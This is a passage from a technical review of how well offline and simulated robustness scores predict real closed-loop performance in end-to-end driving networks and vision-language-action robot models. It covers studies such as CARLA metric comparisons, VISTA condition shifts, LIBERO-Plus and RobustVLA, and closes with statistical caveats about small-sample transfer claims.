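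Changing the score helped too. Codevilla and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.64 with the thresholded relative error, which is the share of images on which the steering error exceeds a fixed fraction α of the correct angle:

$$\text{TRE}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat a_i-a_i|\ge\alpha\,|a_i|\,\big]$$

V is the set of recorded images, aᵢ the expert's steering angle, and âᵢ the network's. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, the network may be wrong by 2 degrees when the correct angle is 20, but only by 0.1 degrees when it is 1. A large error counts no more than a small one, whereas squaring the errors lets a few large ones dominate the average.

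The researchers also checked whether each score would pick the network that drove best in 12 small comparisons, such as between three network depths in one town. The thresholded relative error picked it in 10, and the mean squared error, the usual open-loop score, picked it in 6. Most comparisons had only two to four candidates, so random guessing would get about four or five right, only slightly fewer than the mean squared error did.

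Two of the networks had similar average prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that always crashed made a large, brief steering error in a turn. Such an error barely changes an average over thousands of images, most of them from straight roads, but it is enough to cause a crash.

### Better scores in harder traffic

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested the improved scores on 36 longer CARLA routes, averaging 1.5 km, where the networks also controlled the car's speed. They measured driving quality by multiplying the share of each route the car completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. They compared 82 models, many of them versions of the same network at different stages of training or with some units randomly switched off.

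| Open-loop score | Correlation with successful trips (2018) | Correlation with driving quality (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.39 | – |
| Mean absolute steering error | 0.61 | – |
| Left, straight or right classification error | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | – | 0.69 |

Classification error, which measures only whether the network steers in roughly the right direction, correlated with driving performance more strongly than the other alternative scores in 2018, but only very weakly in 2025. So the finding that a score predicts driving performance may not transfer. A likely reason is that in 2018 the networks only had to steer. In heavier traffic, a car can steer correctly and still hit the vehicle in front because it brakes too late, and a score based on steering doesn't measure braking. The two studies also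 used different measures of driving and different sets of models, so the change in task may not explain the whole difference.

Aich and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to images on which the network is uncertain:

$$\text{UWE}=\sum_{k}\beta_k\;\mathbb{E}\big[u^{\gamma}L_k\big]$$

L_k is an ordinary error measure, such as the absolute error in steering and throttle, and β_k is its weight. The uncertainty u is the variance of the network's outputs when it is run several times on the same image, with different random units switched off each time. The exponent γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. The idea is that most recorded driving is uneventful, while crashes happen in the rare situations that are hard for the network.

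The correlation of 0.69 is about 0.08 higher than that of the best earlier score. It may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers optimised the weights β_k, and a score fitted to one set of models usually does less well on another. However, the correlation stayed at about 0.7 when they used the uncertainties from a single network to score all the models. This suggests the method works mainly by identifying difficult images, which an engineer could also do in other ways.

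Another approach, used by the planning benchmark NAVSIM, is to simulate a few seconds of driving from each recorded scene. NAVSIM scores collisions, progress and comfort, but the other vehicles don't react to the car. In the CARLA tests, its score predicted driving quality less well than the uncertainty-weighted error did. Aich and colleagues suggest that its assumptions about other vehicles are too accommodating. They also cite earlier work in which a simple planner without vision did about as well as leading systems on an open-loop leaderboard. A high rank on such a leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a system uses its cameras well.

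Experiments with physical vehicles are rarer. When Aich and colleagues drove small robot cars past traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error again had the highest correlations. On longer outdoor routes, the ordinary absolute error predicted overall driving quality better. In *lidar as camera for end to end driving*, networks steered a full-sized Lexus along a section of a gravel rally track in Estonia. Some used camera images and others used images made from LiDAR measurements, but they were otherwise trained the same way. The LiDAR images made the driving more robust to changes in light and weather. The networks didn't control the speed, so this test, like the one from 2018, covers only steering.

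### Twenty-one architectures in five conditions

The correlations above come mostly from networks that differ in how well they drive even in an ordinary town. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when every network is carefully trained. They compared nine convolutional networks with 12 networks that divide the image into patches, including vision transformers and simpler networks that mix information between patches without a transformer's attention mechanism.

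The researchers recorded about five hours of driving in different seasons and at different times of day. All 21 networks learned to steer from only the summer and winter recordings. Each then drove 200 times at constant speed in each of five conditions in VISTA, a simulator that creates new camera views from real recordings. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. The table shows crash counts for seven of the networks.

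| Network | Summer | Winter | Autumn | Spring | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 0 | 0 | 13 | 24 | 108 |
| ResNet18 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 57 | 118 |
| ViT-S | 0 | 0 | 21 | 40 | 70 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0 | 0 | 22 | 67 | 118 |
| MLP-Tiny-S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 63 | 110 |
| gMLP-S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 31 |
| FNet-S | 0 | 0 | 48 | 71 | 54 |

None of the 21 networks crashed in summer or winter, although their open-loop errors differed. Once the networks were good enough for these familiar conditions, a lower open-loop error made no difference to crashes. The task was fairly easy, since the cars only had to follow a lane.

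In unfamiliar conditions, every network crashed, and the ranking depended on the condition. The plain convolutional network ranked first in spring but thirteenth at night, while FNet-S ranked last in spring but third at night. The rank correlations, calculated from the published crash counts, are about 0.2 between autumn and spring, 0.3 between autumn and night, and 0.1 between spring and night. With 21 networks, none of these is clearly different from zero. An open-loop test on summer and winter images produces only one ranking, so it can't match all three of these rankings, which barely agree with each other.

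The counts probably overstate how much the architecture matters, because the driving results seem to come from one trained network per design, and a second network trained the same way might crash more or less often. That would make the ranking even less useful to an engineer. The same group found a similar contrast in its work on adversarial training, where networks that drove safely in summer crashed often in autumn.

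Lechner and colleagues attribute the perfect record in familiar conditions to their training recipe. They tuned the learning rate and regularisation separately for each design and trained for 600,000 steps without stopping early. They warmed up briefly at a tenth of the chosen learning rate, then used the full rate and later reduced it in stages. They also varied the brightness and colours of the images, and added views from cars pointing in the wrong direction, paired with the steering needed to recover. They didn't remove these measures one at a time, so we can't tell from the study which mattered. The recovery examples are the most likely cause, because they address compounding errors directly and are similar to the side-camera images that improved open-loop testing in CARLA.

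The researchers repeated the comparison on 13 Atari games, where networks imitated a program that already played well. Most designs scored close to that program, and no design was consistently best. Exceptions included two networks that scored −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, while the others scored between 10 and 13. Blurring the screen, changing its brightness, adding noise or hiding part of it lowered scores considerably. In Q*bert, average scores fell from 12,000–13,200 to 5,700–9,200. Convolutional networks did slightly better on the original games, and patch-based networks did slightly better on the altered ones.

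### Changing one condition at a time

A night drive in a city can differ from a daytime drive in the country in several ways, so a single crash rate doesn't show what caused the crashes. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied five factors in VISTA: the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the car met other cars or animals. Their main training data showed rural roads on dry summer days with other cars. They tested each policy in conditions that differed from the training data in one, two or three factors.

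They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on the camera images. They also trained small transformers on the features of three large pretrained networks with frozen weights, DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2. DINO learned from images alone, and CLIP and BLIP-2 from images with text. The table gives the percentage of runs that each policy completed. The policies marked "16 frames" used a short sequence of images instead of a single image.

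| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Recurrent convolutional, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DINO features | – | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| CLIP features | – | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

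For the single-image networks without pretrained features, most of the decline came with the first change. The convolutional network went from completing every run to completing 41%, so its perfect record in familiar conditions did not predict the drop. Mallak and Maalouf describe the 16-frame policies as more resilient to the first change, but these policies completed only about 60% of runs before anything changed. After one change, the single-image transformer still completed more runs than either 16-frame policy.

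The frozen features gave by far the best results. Here, robust features learned from general images helped in driving, much as frozen ImageNet backbones kept some of their robustness in object detection. The features also made the policies slower. The plain transformer took about 17 milliseconds per image, the DINO policy about 2.4 times as long, and the BLIP-2 policy about 2.4 seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph covers more than 30 m in 2.4 seconds, so the BLIP-2 policy as tested could not steer a real car.

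The transformer's lead over the convolutional network conflicts with the earlier comparison of 21 designs, in which the plain convolutional network did about as well as the vision transformers. Lechner and colleagues tuned each design separately, whereas Mallak and Maalouf mostly used the same settings for every design, and those settings may have suited the transformer better. The advantage of transformers may therefore depend on the training settings.

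These runs were also short, lasting at most 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or about 6.7 seconds, so a policy that would leave the road after ten seconds counted as successful. Longer runs would give errors more time to compound.

### Whether the effects of two changes add up

Some factors mattered much more than others. Moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each lowered success by 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain lowered it by 7%. For policies trained in summer, success fell by about 10% in autumn and 15% in spring.

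The losses from separate factors didn't add up, so an engineer couldn't predict the effect of a combination by testing each factor separately and summing the results. The sum for urban roads and night driving was a drop in success of about 62%, but the actual drop was 29%, slightly less than for either change alone.

Such a prediction was far off for the BLIP-2 policy. The policy completed 92.1% of runs on rural roads at night and 60.6% on urban roads by day. Adding the two losses gives a prediction of 52.7% for urban roads at night, but the policy completed 84.8%. Darkness seemed to make urban driving easier. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights may make important edges stand out. Another possibility is that the urban night scenes came from an easier road. VISTA builds its scenes from recorded drives, so changing the time of day probably also changes the street and the traffic.

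The same problem affects the averages for one, two and three changes. The BLIP-2 policy's average rises slightly from 89.0% with one change to 89.8% with three, but this doesn't mean that the additional changes help. The difficult urban day pulls down the one-change average, and the three-change average comes from only three environments, one of which is a snowy rural road where the policy completed 98.7% of runs.

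Mallak and Maalouf also report that some combinations of changes were much worse than single changes. Moving from a spring day to a summer night lowered success by 81%, and they conclude that season and time of day can make each other's effects worse. However, the 31% for darkness is an average that includes policies trained in summer, while the 81% is for policies trained in spring. To show that the effects reinforce each other, they would need to compare both single losses with the combined loss for the same policies.

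Some of the advice on training data also needs care:

- Training on snowy winter days gave 98% success after one change, compared with 65% for summer training. But among the 16 environments in their published results, only one differs from the winter training data in a single factor, and the difference is that animals replace cars. That was one of the mildest changes.
- The reported gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recorded drives instead of 5 compares summer training with spring training. With summer training in both cases, success rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points.
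- Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its success on urban roads by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, and lowered it in the original conditions by less than 2 points.

The third result is the most useful because it compares the same type of policy in the same test environment. It suggests that variety in the training data can help even with a change the new data doesn't include.

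### Training on damaged images

Collecting recordings in every condition is expensive, so researchers also damage ordinary images artificially and train on those. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, used nine simple kinds of damage: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values. Their method repeats three steps:

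1. It tests the current network on several levels of each kind of damage.
2. For each kind, it selects the level at which the network steers worst.
3. It trains the network on the nine selected sets of damaged images together with the clean ones.

The method ends by training the network briefly on clean images alone, stopping if overall accuracy starts to fall. It follows the logic of adversarial training, but takes the worst case from a short list of realistic kinds of damage rather than from tiny changes to individual pixels. It doesn't need gradients, which are hard to calculate for damage such as lens distortion.

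The researchers measure the share of a network's steering angles that fall within a tolerance of the correct angle. They average this share over six tolerances, the largest 50 times the smallest, to get the network's score. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, compared with a network trained only on clean images. The unseen damage consisted of snow, frost, fog, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression from ImageNet-C.

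| Training method | Clean images | One kind of damage | Combined damage | Unseen damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All damaged images | −0.44 | 19.97 | 11.97 | 7.92 |
| An earlier form of adversarial training | −0.65 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 8.17 |
| AugMix (blends of altered images) | −5.23 | 15.01 | 15.45 | 8.85 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2.12 | 23.92 | 22.12 | 13.81 |

The method improved steering on images with types of damage that the network hadn't trained on, without reducing its accuracy on clean images. Some of the unseen damage, such as motion blur, resembles the training damage, but fog and snow are less similar. The gains varied with the network and the data. With a much larger network and recordings from Honda, steering on unseen damage improved by 5.3 points, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 1 point.

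The method also worked in other tasks. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of damaged photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the average classification error to 22.0%, compared with 38.3% for AugMix and 55.6% for ordinary training. Part of this lead may arise because the method normally uses noise and blur in training, and CIFAR-100-C includes both. In object detection for driving, it improved average precision by about 3 to 5 points in most tests. PRIME, another way of altering training images, had made detectors worse, so success in detection seems to depend on the particular method and its settings.

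Shen and colleagues tested steering only on recorded images. A smaller steering error on a foggy image should make a crash less likely, but the CARLA results show that average error can be a weak predictor of driving performance. Lechner and colleagues varied brightness, saturation, hue and gamma during training, but their 21 networks still crashed in 16% to 67% of the night runs in closed-loop tests.

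## From visual benchmarks to robot manipulation

Engineers have to test a robot arm, like a car, in a closed loop, which is slow. For every image network they consider, they have to train a policy on its features and run it many times in each set of conditions. A measurement on ordinary photographs would save most of this work if it predicted whether the arm would still succeed under new lighting or on a cluttered table.

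### Fifteen pretrained networks

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) searched for such a measurement in *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They collected 15 image networks trained by other researchers. Eleven had learned from general pictures, mostly from ImageNet. The other four (R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP) were meant for robots and had learned largely from videos of people handling objects.

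The researchers froze each network and trained small policies on its features, using ten expert demonstrations per task. The simulated tasks were five kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave, and five tabletop tasks, such as hammering a nail. With three training runs and two camera angles per task, each network had 60 policies. The researchers then tested these policies on the same tasks under different lighting, with different textures, or with one, three or nine extra objects in the scene.

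In the original scenes, R3M and VIP did better than the standard networks. In the changed scenes, the best of the four robot networks ranked only seventh. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet with the self-supervised method DINO beat R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of change except extra objects on the tabletop. R3M was trained on more than three times as many images, and its videos looked more like the robot tasks. Training on data that resembles the task therefore does not always produce the most robustness. This is consistent with the good results of frozen general-purpose features in simulated driving.

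### Shape bias and other predictors

A classifier can recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. To find out which it relies on, researchers make images in which the two disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the outline:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

N_shape is the number of images that the classifier labels by shape, and N_texture is the number that it labels by texture. Images that get any other label don't count. A classifier that labels 60 images by shape and 20 by texture has a shape bias of 0.75.

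There were good reasons to expect shape bias to make robot policies more robust. A new tablecloth or lamp changes the colours and surfaces in a scene but not a mug's outline, so a policy that relies on outlines should cope better with such changes. People also rely heavily on shape, and earlier research had found that convolutional classifiers became more robust as their shape bias increased.

Burns and colleagues also tested how well vision transformers separate objects from their background. These networks give each patch of an image an attention weight, which controls how much the patch contributes to the network's summary of the image. In some networks, the weights concentrate on the main object without being trained to do so. The researchers turned the weights into a mask and measured its overlap (intersection over union) with the labelled objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. This measurement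 requires no robot data or further training.

The table shows how each measurement related to success in the changed scenes.

| Measurement | Networks compared | Relationship with success in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the original scenes | All 15 | Positive, with large exceptions |
| ImageNet accuracy | 7 vision transformers | Weak |
| Shape bias | 7 vision transformers | Almost none |
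| Shape bias | 3 ResNets | Strong |
| Segmentation score | 10 vision transformers | Strong |

The exceptions in the first row can be severe. Policies built on the smaller MVP network succeeded in 39.9% of trials in the original scenes and 6.6% in the changed ones, so the linear relationship between original and shifted accuracy in image classification does not reliably predict success in changed scenes.

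The strong result for shape bias comes from three ResNets, which would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six even if shape bias had nothing to do with robustness. The vision transformers are better evidence and suggest that shape bias isn't necessary for robustness. The DINO transformer did well in changed scenes without a strong shape bias, while a ResNet trained with the same method had a strong one. But a transformer trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles, a technique meant to increase reliance on shape, also did well. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the variety of image alterations in its training.

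The segmentation score is the most promising predictor, probably because a policy whose features pick out the mug should be less affected by the table. The networks with the highest scores also continued to outperform the others as the number of extra objects rose.

However, the predictors weren't all compared on the same networks. Measuring ImageNet accuracy and shape bias requires a trained output layer, which five networks lacked. These included both versions of MVP, so the smaller one, which collapsed to 6.6%, counted towards the segmentation result but not the shape bias or ImageNet accuracy results. One extreme case can raise a correlation a lot when there are only ten points. Comparing all the measurements on the same seven transformers would be fairer.

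### When the camera or the robot moves

Each policy in these experiments performed one task. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, so a single model can perform many tasks. Several succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks and tested ten models, some of them variants of the same design. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published results.

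| What changed | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62.1 | 19.1 | 90.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 | 44.9 | 87.6 |
| Image noise and blur | 39.8 | 9.7 | 70.3 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 15.2 | 60.9 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0 | 72.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 14.0 | 49.7 |
| Background textures | 23.1 | 2.8 | 64.6 |

The UniVLA model fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved, and π0, a widely used model, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Image benchmarks such as ImageNet-C add noise and blur, but they don't move the camera or change an arm's starting pose. An engineer who chose an image network by its ImageNet-C score would therefore learn little about how it handles the two changes that hurt these robots most.

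An extra camera on the robot's wrist seemed to help. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, succeeded in 59.7% of trials after the camera change, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. But the researchers moved only the external camera, so the wrist camera's mounting and field of view stayed the same. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when the external view was black, and nearly always failed when both views were black. The wrist camera gives the robot a backup, much as a car's tracker can make up for a missed detection, but this doesn't mean the network has learned to handle a new viewpoint.

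Fei and colleagues also tested two changes to the object layout separately. Adding unrelated objects barely affected five of the models, but moving the target object sharply lowered success. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where the targets usually are. Testing only with added objects would have made these models look much more capable.

Combining two changes did more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s_A and s_B the rates with one change each, and s_AB the rate with both. If each change preserves the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, then:

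$$s_{AB}=\frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of original trials, 59.7% with a new viewpoint and 37.2% with a new starting pose, so its predicted success rate with both changes is about 23%. Across the pairs of changes that Fei and colleagues tested on OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate was consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. In simulated driving, however, Mallak and Maalouf found that urban roads and darkness together did less harm than predicted. How changes combine therefore also has to be tested in each domain.

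Training on varied scenes helped with some changes more than others. The researchers generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with the same kinds of variation as the test and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. These gains show that the model can learn to handle kinds of change it has trained on, but because the same automated process produced the training and test variations, they don't show whether it would cope with other kinds.

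### Robustness from ignoring the instruction

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop in success. This could mean that the models interpret language well, or that they make little use of it. To find out, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on the group of tasks that involve picking up different objects, and dropped substantially only on long, multi-step tasks.

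They then changed the goal, for example by replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene containing both. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to keep picking up the original object. A model that has always picked up the soup in a particular scene can succeed without using the instruction, so rewording the instruction doesn't reduce its success.

This is convincing evidence for OpenVLA-OFT on those tasks, but it doesn't explain all the language results. The original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points when the instructions were reworded, so the wording affected it. An engineer can tell whether a robot understands instructions or ignores them by also testing a blank instruction and one that asks for a different task. A robot that understands language should do well with the reworded instruction and stop doing the original task when the request changes.

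### Disturbances to sensing, language and action

A robot that sees clearly and follows instructions can still fail if its motors don't move exactly as commanded. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 perturbations across four modalities: five to the robot's actions, six to its camera images, three to its environment and three to its instructions. They report that action was the most fragile modality, and that making a model robust to visual changes did not make it more robust in the other three.

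The visually robust model was BYOVLA, which finds irrelevant parts of the image that disturb the policy and paints over them before the policy acts. Guo and colleagues applied it to π0 and compared it with their own training method. The table gives average success rates in percent, calculated from their results.

| Model | Action | Camera images | Environment | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
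| π0 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 80.9 |
| π0 with BYOVLA | 43.6 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| π0 trained on action noise only | 52.8 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| π0 trained on altered inputs only | 48.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| π0 trained on both | 53.3 | 90.0 | 76.9 | 88.5 |

BYOVLA is a weak test of whether visual robustness helps elsewhere. It improved success with altered camera images by only 4 points, so there was little visual robustness to transfer. It also leaves the policy unchanged, and repainting an image can hardly correct a faulty motor.

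The researchers' own training experiments provide better evidence. Training on altered inputs raised success under action disturbances by 4 points, even though it included no action noise. Training on action noise raised success with dead camera pixels from 20.8% to 40.8%, but didn't improve average success across the camera-image disturbances. Robustness can carry over between modalities, but the effect is small and uneven, and training for every modality works much better.

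The method adapts adversarial training to robots. For actions, it uses projected gradient descent to find the small change to a demonstrated action that raises the training loss most, then trains on both the original and the changed action. For inputs, it has to choose among many kinds of perturbation, such as image noise or reworded instructions. At training step n, it picks the perturbation i with the highest value of:

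$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

Here rᵢ measures how much perturbation i raises the loss, nᵢ is the number of times the method has used it, and α sets how much extra weight the method gives to rarely used perturbations. Training therefore concentrates on the most harmful perturbations but still includes the others.

This selection mattered, because choosing input perturbations at random gave an average success rate of 61.8% across all 17 tests, slightly below the 62.6% of ordinary π0. The full method reached 76.6%. Without any perturbation, it succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 96.0% for ordinary π0. Adversarial training had badly damaged some earlier robot controllers, but these results show that the idea can transfer to robots if researchers adapt it to the task. However, the gains are largest for perturbations like those in training. When the robot was pushed by an external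 force, which the training didn't include, the gain was less than 4 points.

### Rankings under perturbation

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 perturbations, each at three levels of severity. It separated camera images from proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper. Each model completed 200 trials without perturbation and 13,200 with one.

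| Model | Success without perturbation | Success with perturbation | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

Perturbation changed the order only in the middle of the table, where CogACT moved from fifth to third. The rank correlation between clean and perturbed success rates is about 0.88. CogACT's original rank is weak evidence, because the difference between 94% and 95% over 200 trials is two trials. The clean score identified the weakest model but couldn't separate AVA-VLA from CogACT, which were almost 9 points apart under perturbation. Ordinary accuracy was similarly unhelpful for choosing among image classifiers of nearly equal quality.

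The size of the overall drop is less certain. π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to 74.5% under the mildest image compression, a JPEG quality of 90 out of 100. The mildest noise, shadows and joint-sensor errors gave almost the same result, between 74% and 76%. With extra objects in the scene, its success rate rose from 75.5% with one object to 93% with five. Clutter shouldn't make a task easier, so the way the perturbed trials were run may account for part of the loss. In tests by Guo and colleagues, which also used LIBERO, changed lighting lowered π0's success rate by less than 2 points. Comparisons between models and perturbations in *LIBERO-MOR* are therefore probably more reliable than the overall fall from 79–97% to 40–63%.

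The two studies also differ on which modality is most fragile. On average, the seven models kept 61% of their success rate without disturbances when actions were disturbed, compared with 56% for language, 55% for camera images and 54% for proprioception. Such rankings depend on how strong each disturbance is, and there is no natural way to equate an amount of motor noise with an amount of blur. An engineer would do better to estimate how large each disturbance will be on the actual robot.

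The averages also didn't show how badly particular models failed. Under motion blur, UniVLA kept 2% of its clean success rate, while another model kept 69%. At the strongest setting, which removed all proprioception, three models kept 7% or less of their clean success rate, while the other four did about as well as at the mildest setting. To learn what happens when one sensor fails, a carmaker or robot builder would therefore have to test that failure on the exact model in use.

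Adding one distracting clause to the original instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5%, which complicates the finding that the model ignores its instructions. If the instruction had no effect, an extra clause would have done no harm. The model may get little meaning from the text and still produce bad actions when the text looks unusual. Five of the seven models kept at least 60% of their clean success with the same kind of change, so Chen and colleagues suggest examining how the instruction's format affects OpenVLA-OFT.

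### Another simulator

All three of these studies are based on LIBERO, so some of the patterns could come from its particular tasks. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a different simulator, with 28 tasks for one or two robot arms. They trained two models, ACT and π0.5, on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them under 19 perturbations. ACT is a fairly small model that they trained from scratch. π0.5 had already learned from large amounts of web and robot data.

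ACT also showed signs of ignoring language. Rewording the instruction lowered its success by less than 1 point, and removing the instruction or replacing it with random words had almost no effect. π0.5 depended on language but was not robust to changes in wording. In the two-arm tasks, its success fell by 64% in relative terms when the instruction was reworded, 72% when it was missing, 88% when it described another task and 91% when it consisted of random words. The drop for another task is desirable, since a robot should stop doing the original task when asked to do a different one. But a reworded instruction asks for the same task, and rewording did almost as much harm as removing the instruction.

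A better score in the original scenes again did not guarantee robustness. Without perturbation, ACT succeeded more often than π0.5, at 29.2% compared with 21.2% in the one-arm tasks and 44.5% compared with 12.6% in the two-arm tasks. Visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points on average and π0.5's by only 8 to 10. This difference is partly due to π0.5's lower initial success rate, which had less room to fall. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5's pretraining and much larger image network made it more robust, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

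Randomising the objects' starting poses also lowered success in the two-arm tasks, by 41% for ACT and 51% for π0.5 in relative terms. This agrees with the finding on LIBERO that models partly memorise where objects are, although the need to coordinate two arms may also make unfamiliar positions harder to handle.

### Tests on physical robots

The *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-MOR* results above come from simulation. The other three studies included tests on physical robots, but those tests covered only some of each study's simulation findings.

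Burns and colleagues tested their segmentation finding on a two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. They trained one policy starting from MVP and another from MoCo-v3, a general image network of similar size with a high segmentation score. When they changed the lighting and the screwdriver's position, the MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in four of ten trials and the MVP policy in none. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time. The failures are more informative, because the MVP policy couldn't locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy found it reliably but often gripped it in the wrong place. This is what one would expect if segmentation helps a robot find objects, but two networks are too few to show that the segmentation score predicts success in general.

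Guo and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary π0 and their robust version on a physical arm, with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Without disturbance, both succeeded every time. With altered camera images, motor errors, changes to the scene and spoken instructions in dialect or unusual word order, the robust version's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher. This is strong evidence that policies with perfect scores in familiar conditions can still differ greatly in robustness. More demonstrations reduced the difference but didn't remove it. On one task, ordinary π0 improved from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65% with 100, while the robust version went from 92.5% to 95%.

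Morgan and colleagues made the most direct comparison between simulation and reality. They trained ACT on a physical arm and tested it on five tasks, each in its original form and under each of six changes. Across these 35 combinations, the simulated success rate accounted for about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). Simulation better predicted the relative effect of each change. When each success rate was divided by the rate on the unchanged task, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 points on average.

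The simulator's predictions are accurate enough to identify a change that would halve a robot's success, but not to choose between two changes with similar effects. The physical tests covered colours, lighting, object size and a missing instruction, but not a moved camera or randomised starting poses, although changes of this kind were among the most damaging in simulation. The tests also used only one policy, so they can't show whether the best policy in simulation would also be the best on the physical robot.

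## How far results from some domains support claims about another

Morgan and colleagues used one policy and five tasks to compare simulated and physical robots. Many other tests of transfer are about as small, because every extra model or domain costs money. How much a small test can show depends on how many models and domains it covers and on what its scores measure.

### Few models

Suppose a researcher ranks four image classifiers by robustness, builds a detector on each, and finds that the detectors rank in the same order. There are 24 ways to order four models. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, they would match exactly one time in 24 and be exact opposites one time in 24. The two-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result this extreme in either direction, is therefore:

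$$p=\frac{2}{4!}=\frac{2}{24}\approx 0.083$$

A comparison of four models, such as Yamada and Otani's, can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because even perfect agreement between the rankings gives a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. With five models, perfect agreement gives a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

A researcher who predicted in advance that the rankings would agree can ignore the reversed order, which lowers the p-value for four models to 1/24, or 0.042. But the prediction has to name a single comparison, because someone who checks eight combinations of task and corruption has about a 29% chance of at least one perfect match by luck, if the comparisons are independent.

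Estimating a correlation takes more models. If the observed correlation is 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82 with 20 models, and from 0.39 to 0.75 with 50. These intervals assume the models are independent. Ten versions of one network, saved at different stages of training, provide much less information than ten networks designed by different teams.

Random choices in training add further uncertainty. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines those choices. It measured certified robustness, or how often a proof shows that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer. The spread between seeds was larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods. The paper also split 100 robustness properties into two halves and compared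 each seed's results on them. The correlation was strong for handwritten digits but weak for images of frost on Mars, so a network that looks robust on one test set may owe that result to its seed.

Luck can also hide a real relationship. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in two scores that come from lasting differences between the models, and the rest is independent noise, the observed correlation is roughly:

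$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If half the variation in each score is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4. A weak correlation between scores from single training runs is therefore poor evidence against transfer. Training each design several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise.

### Few domains

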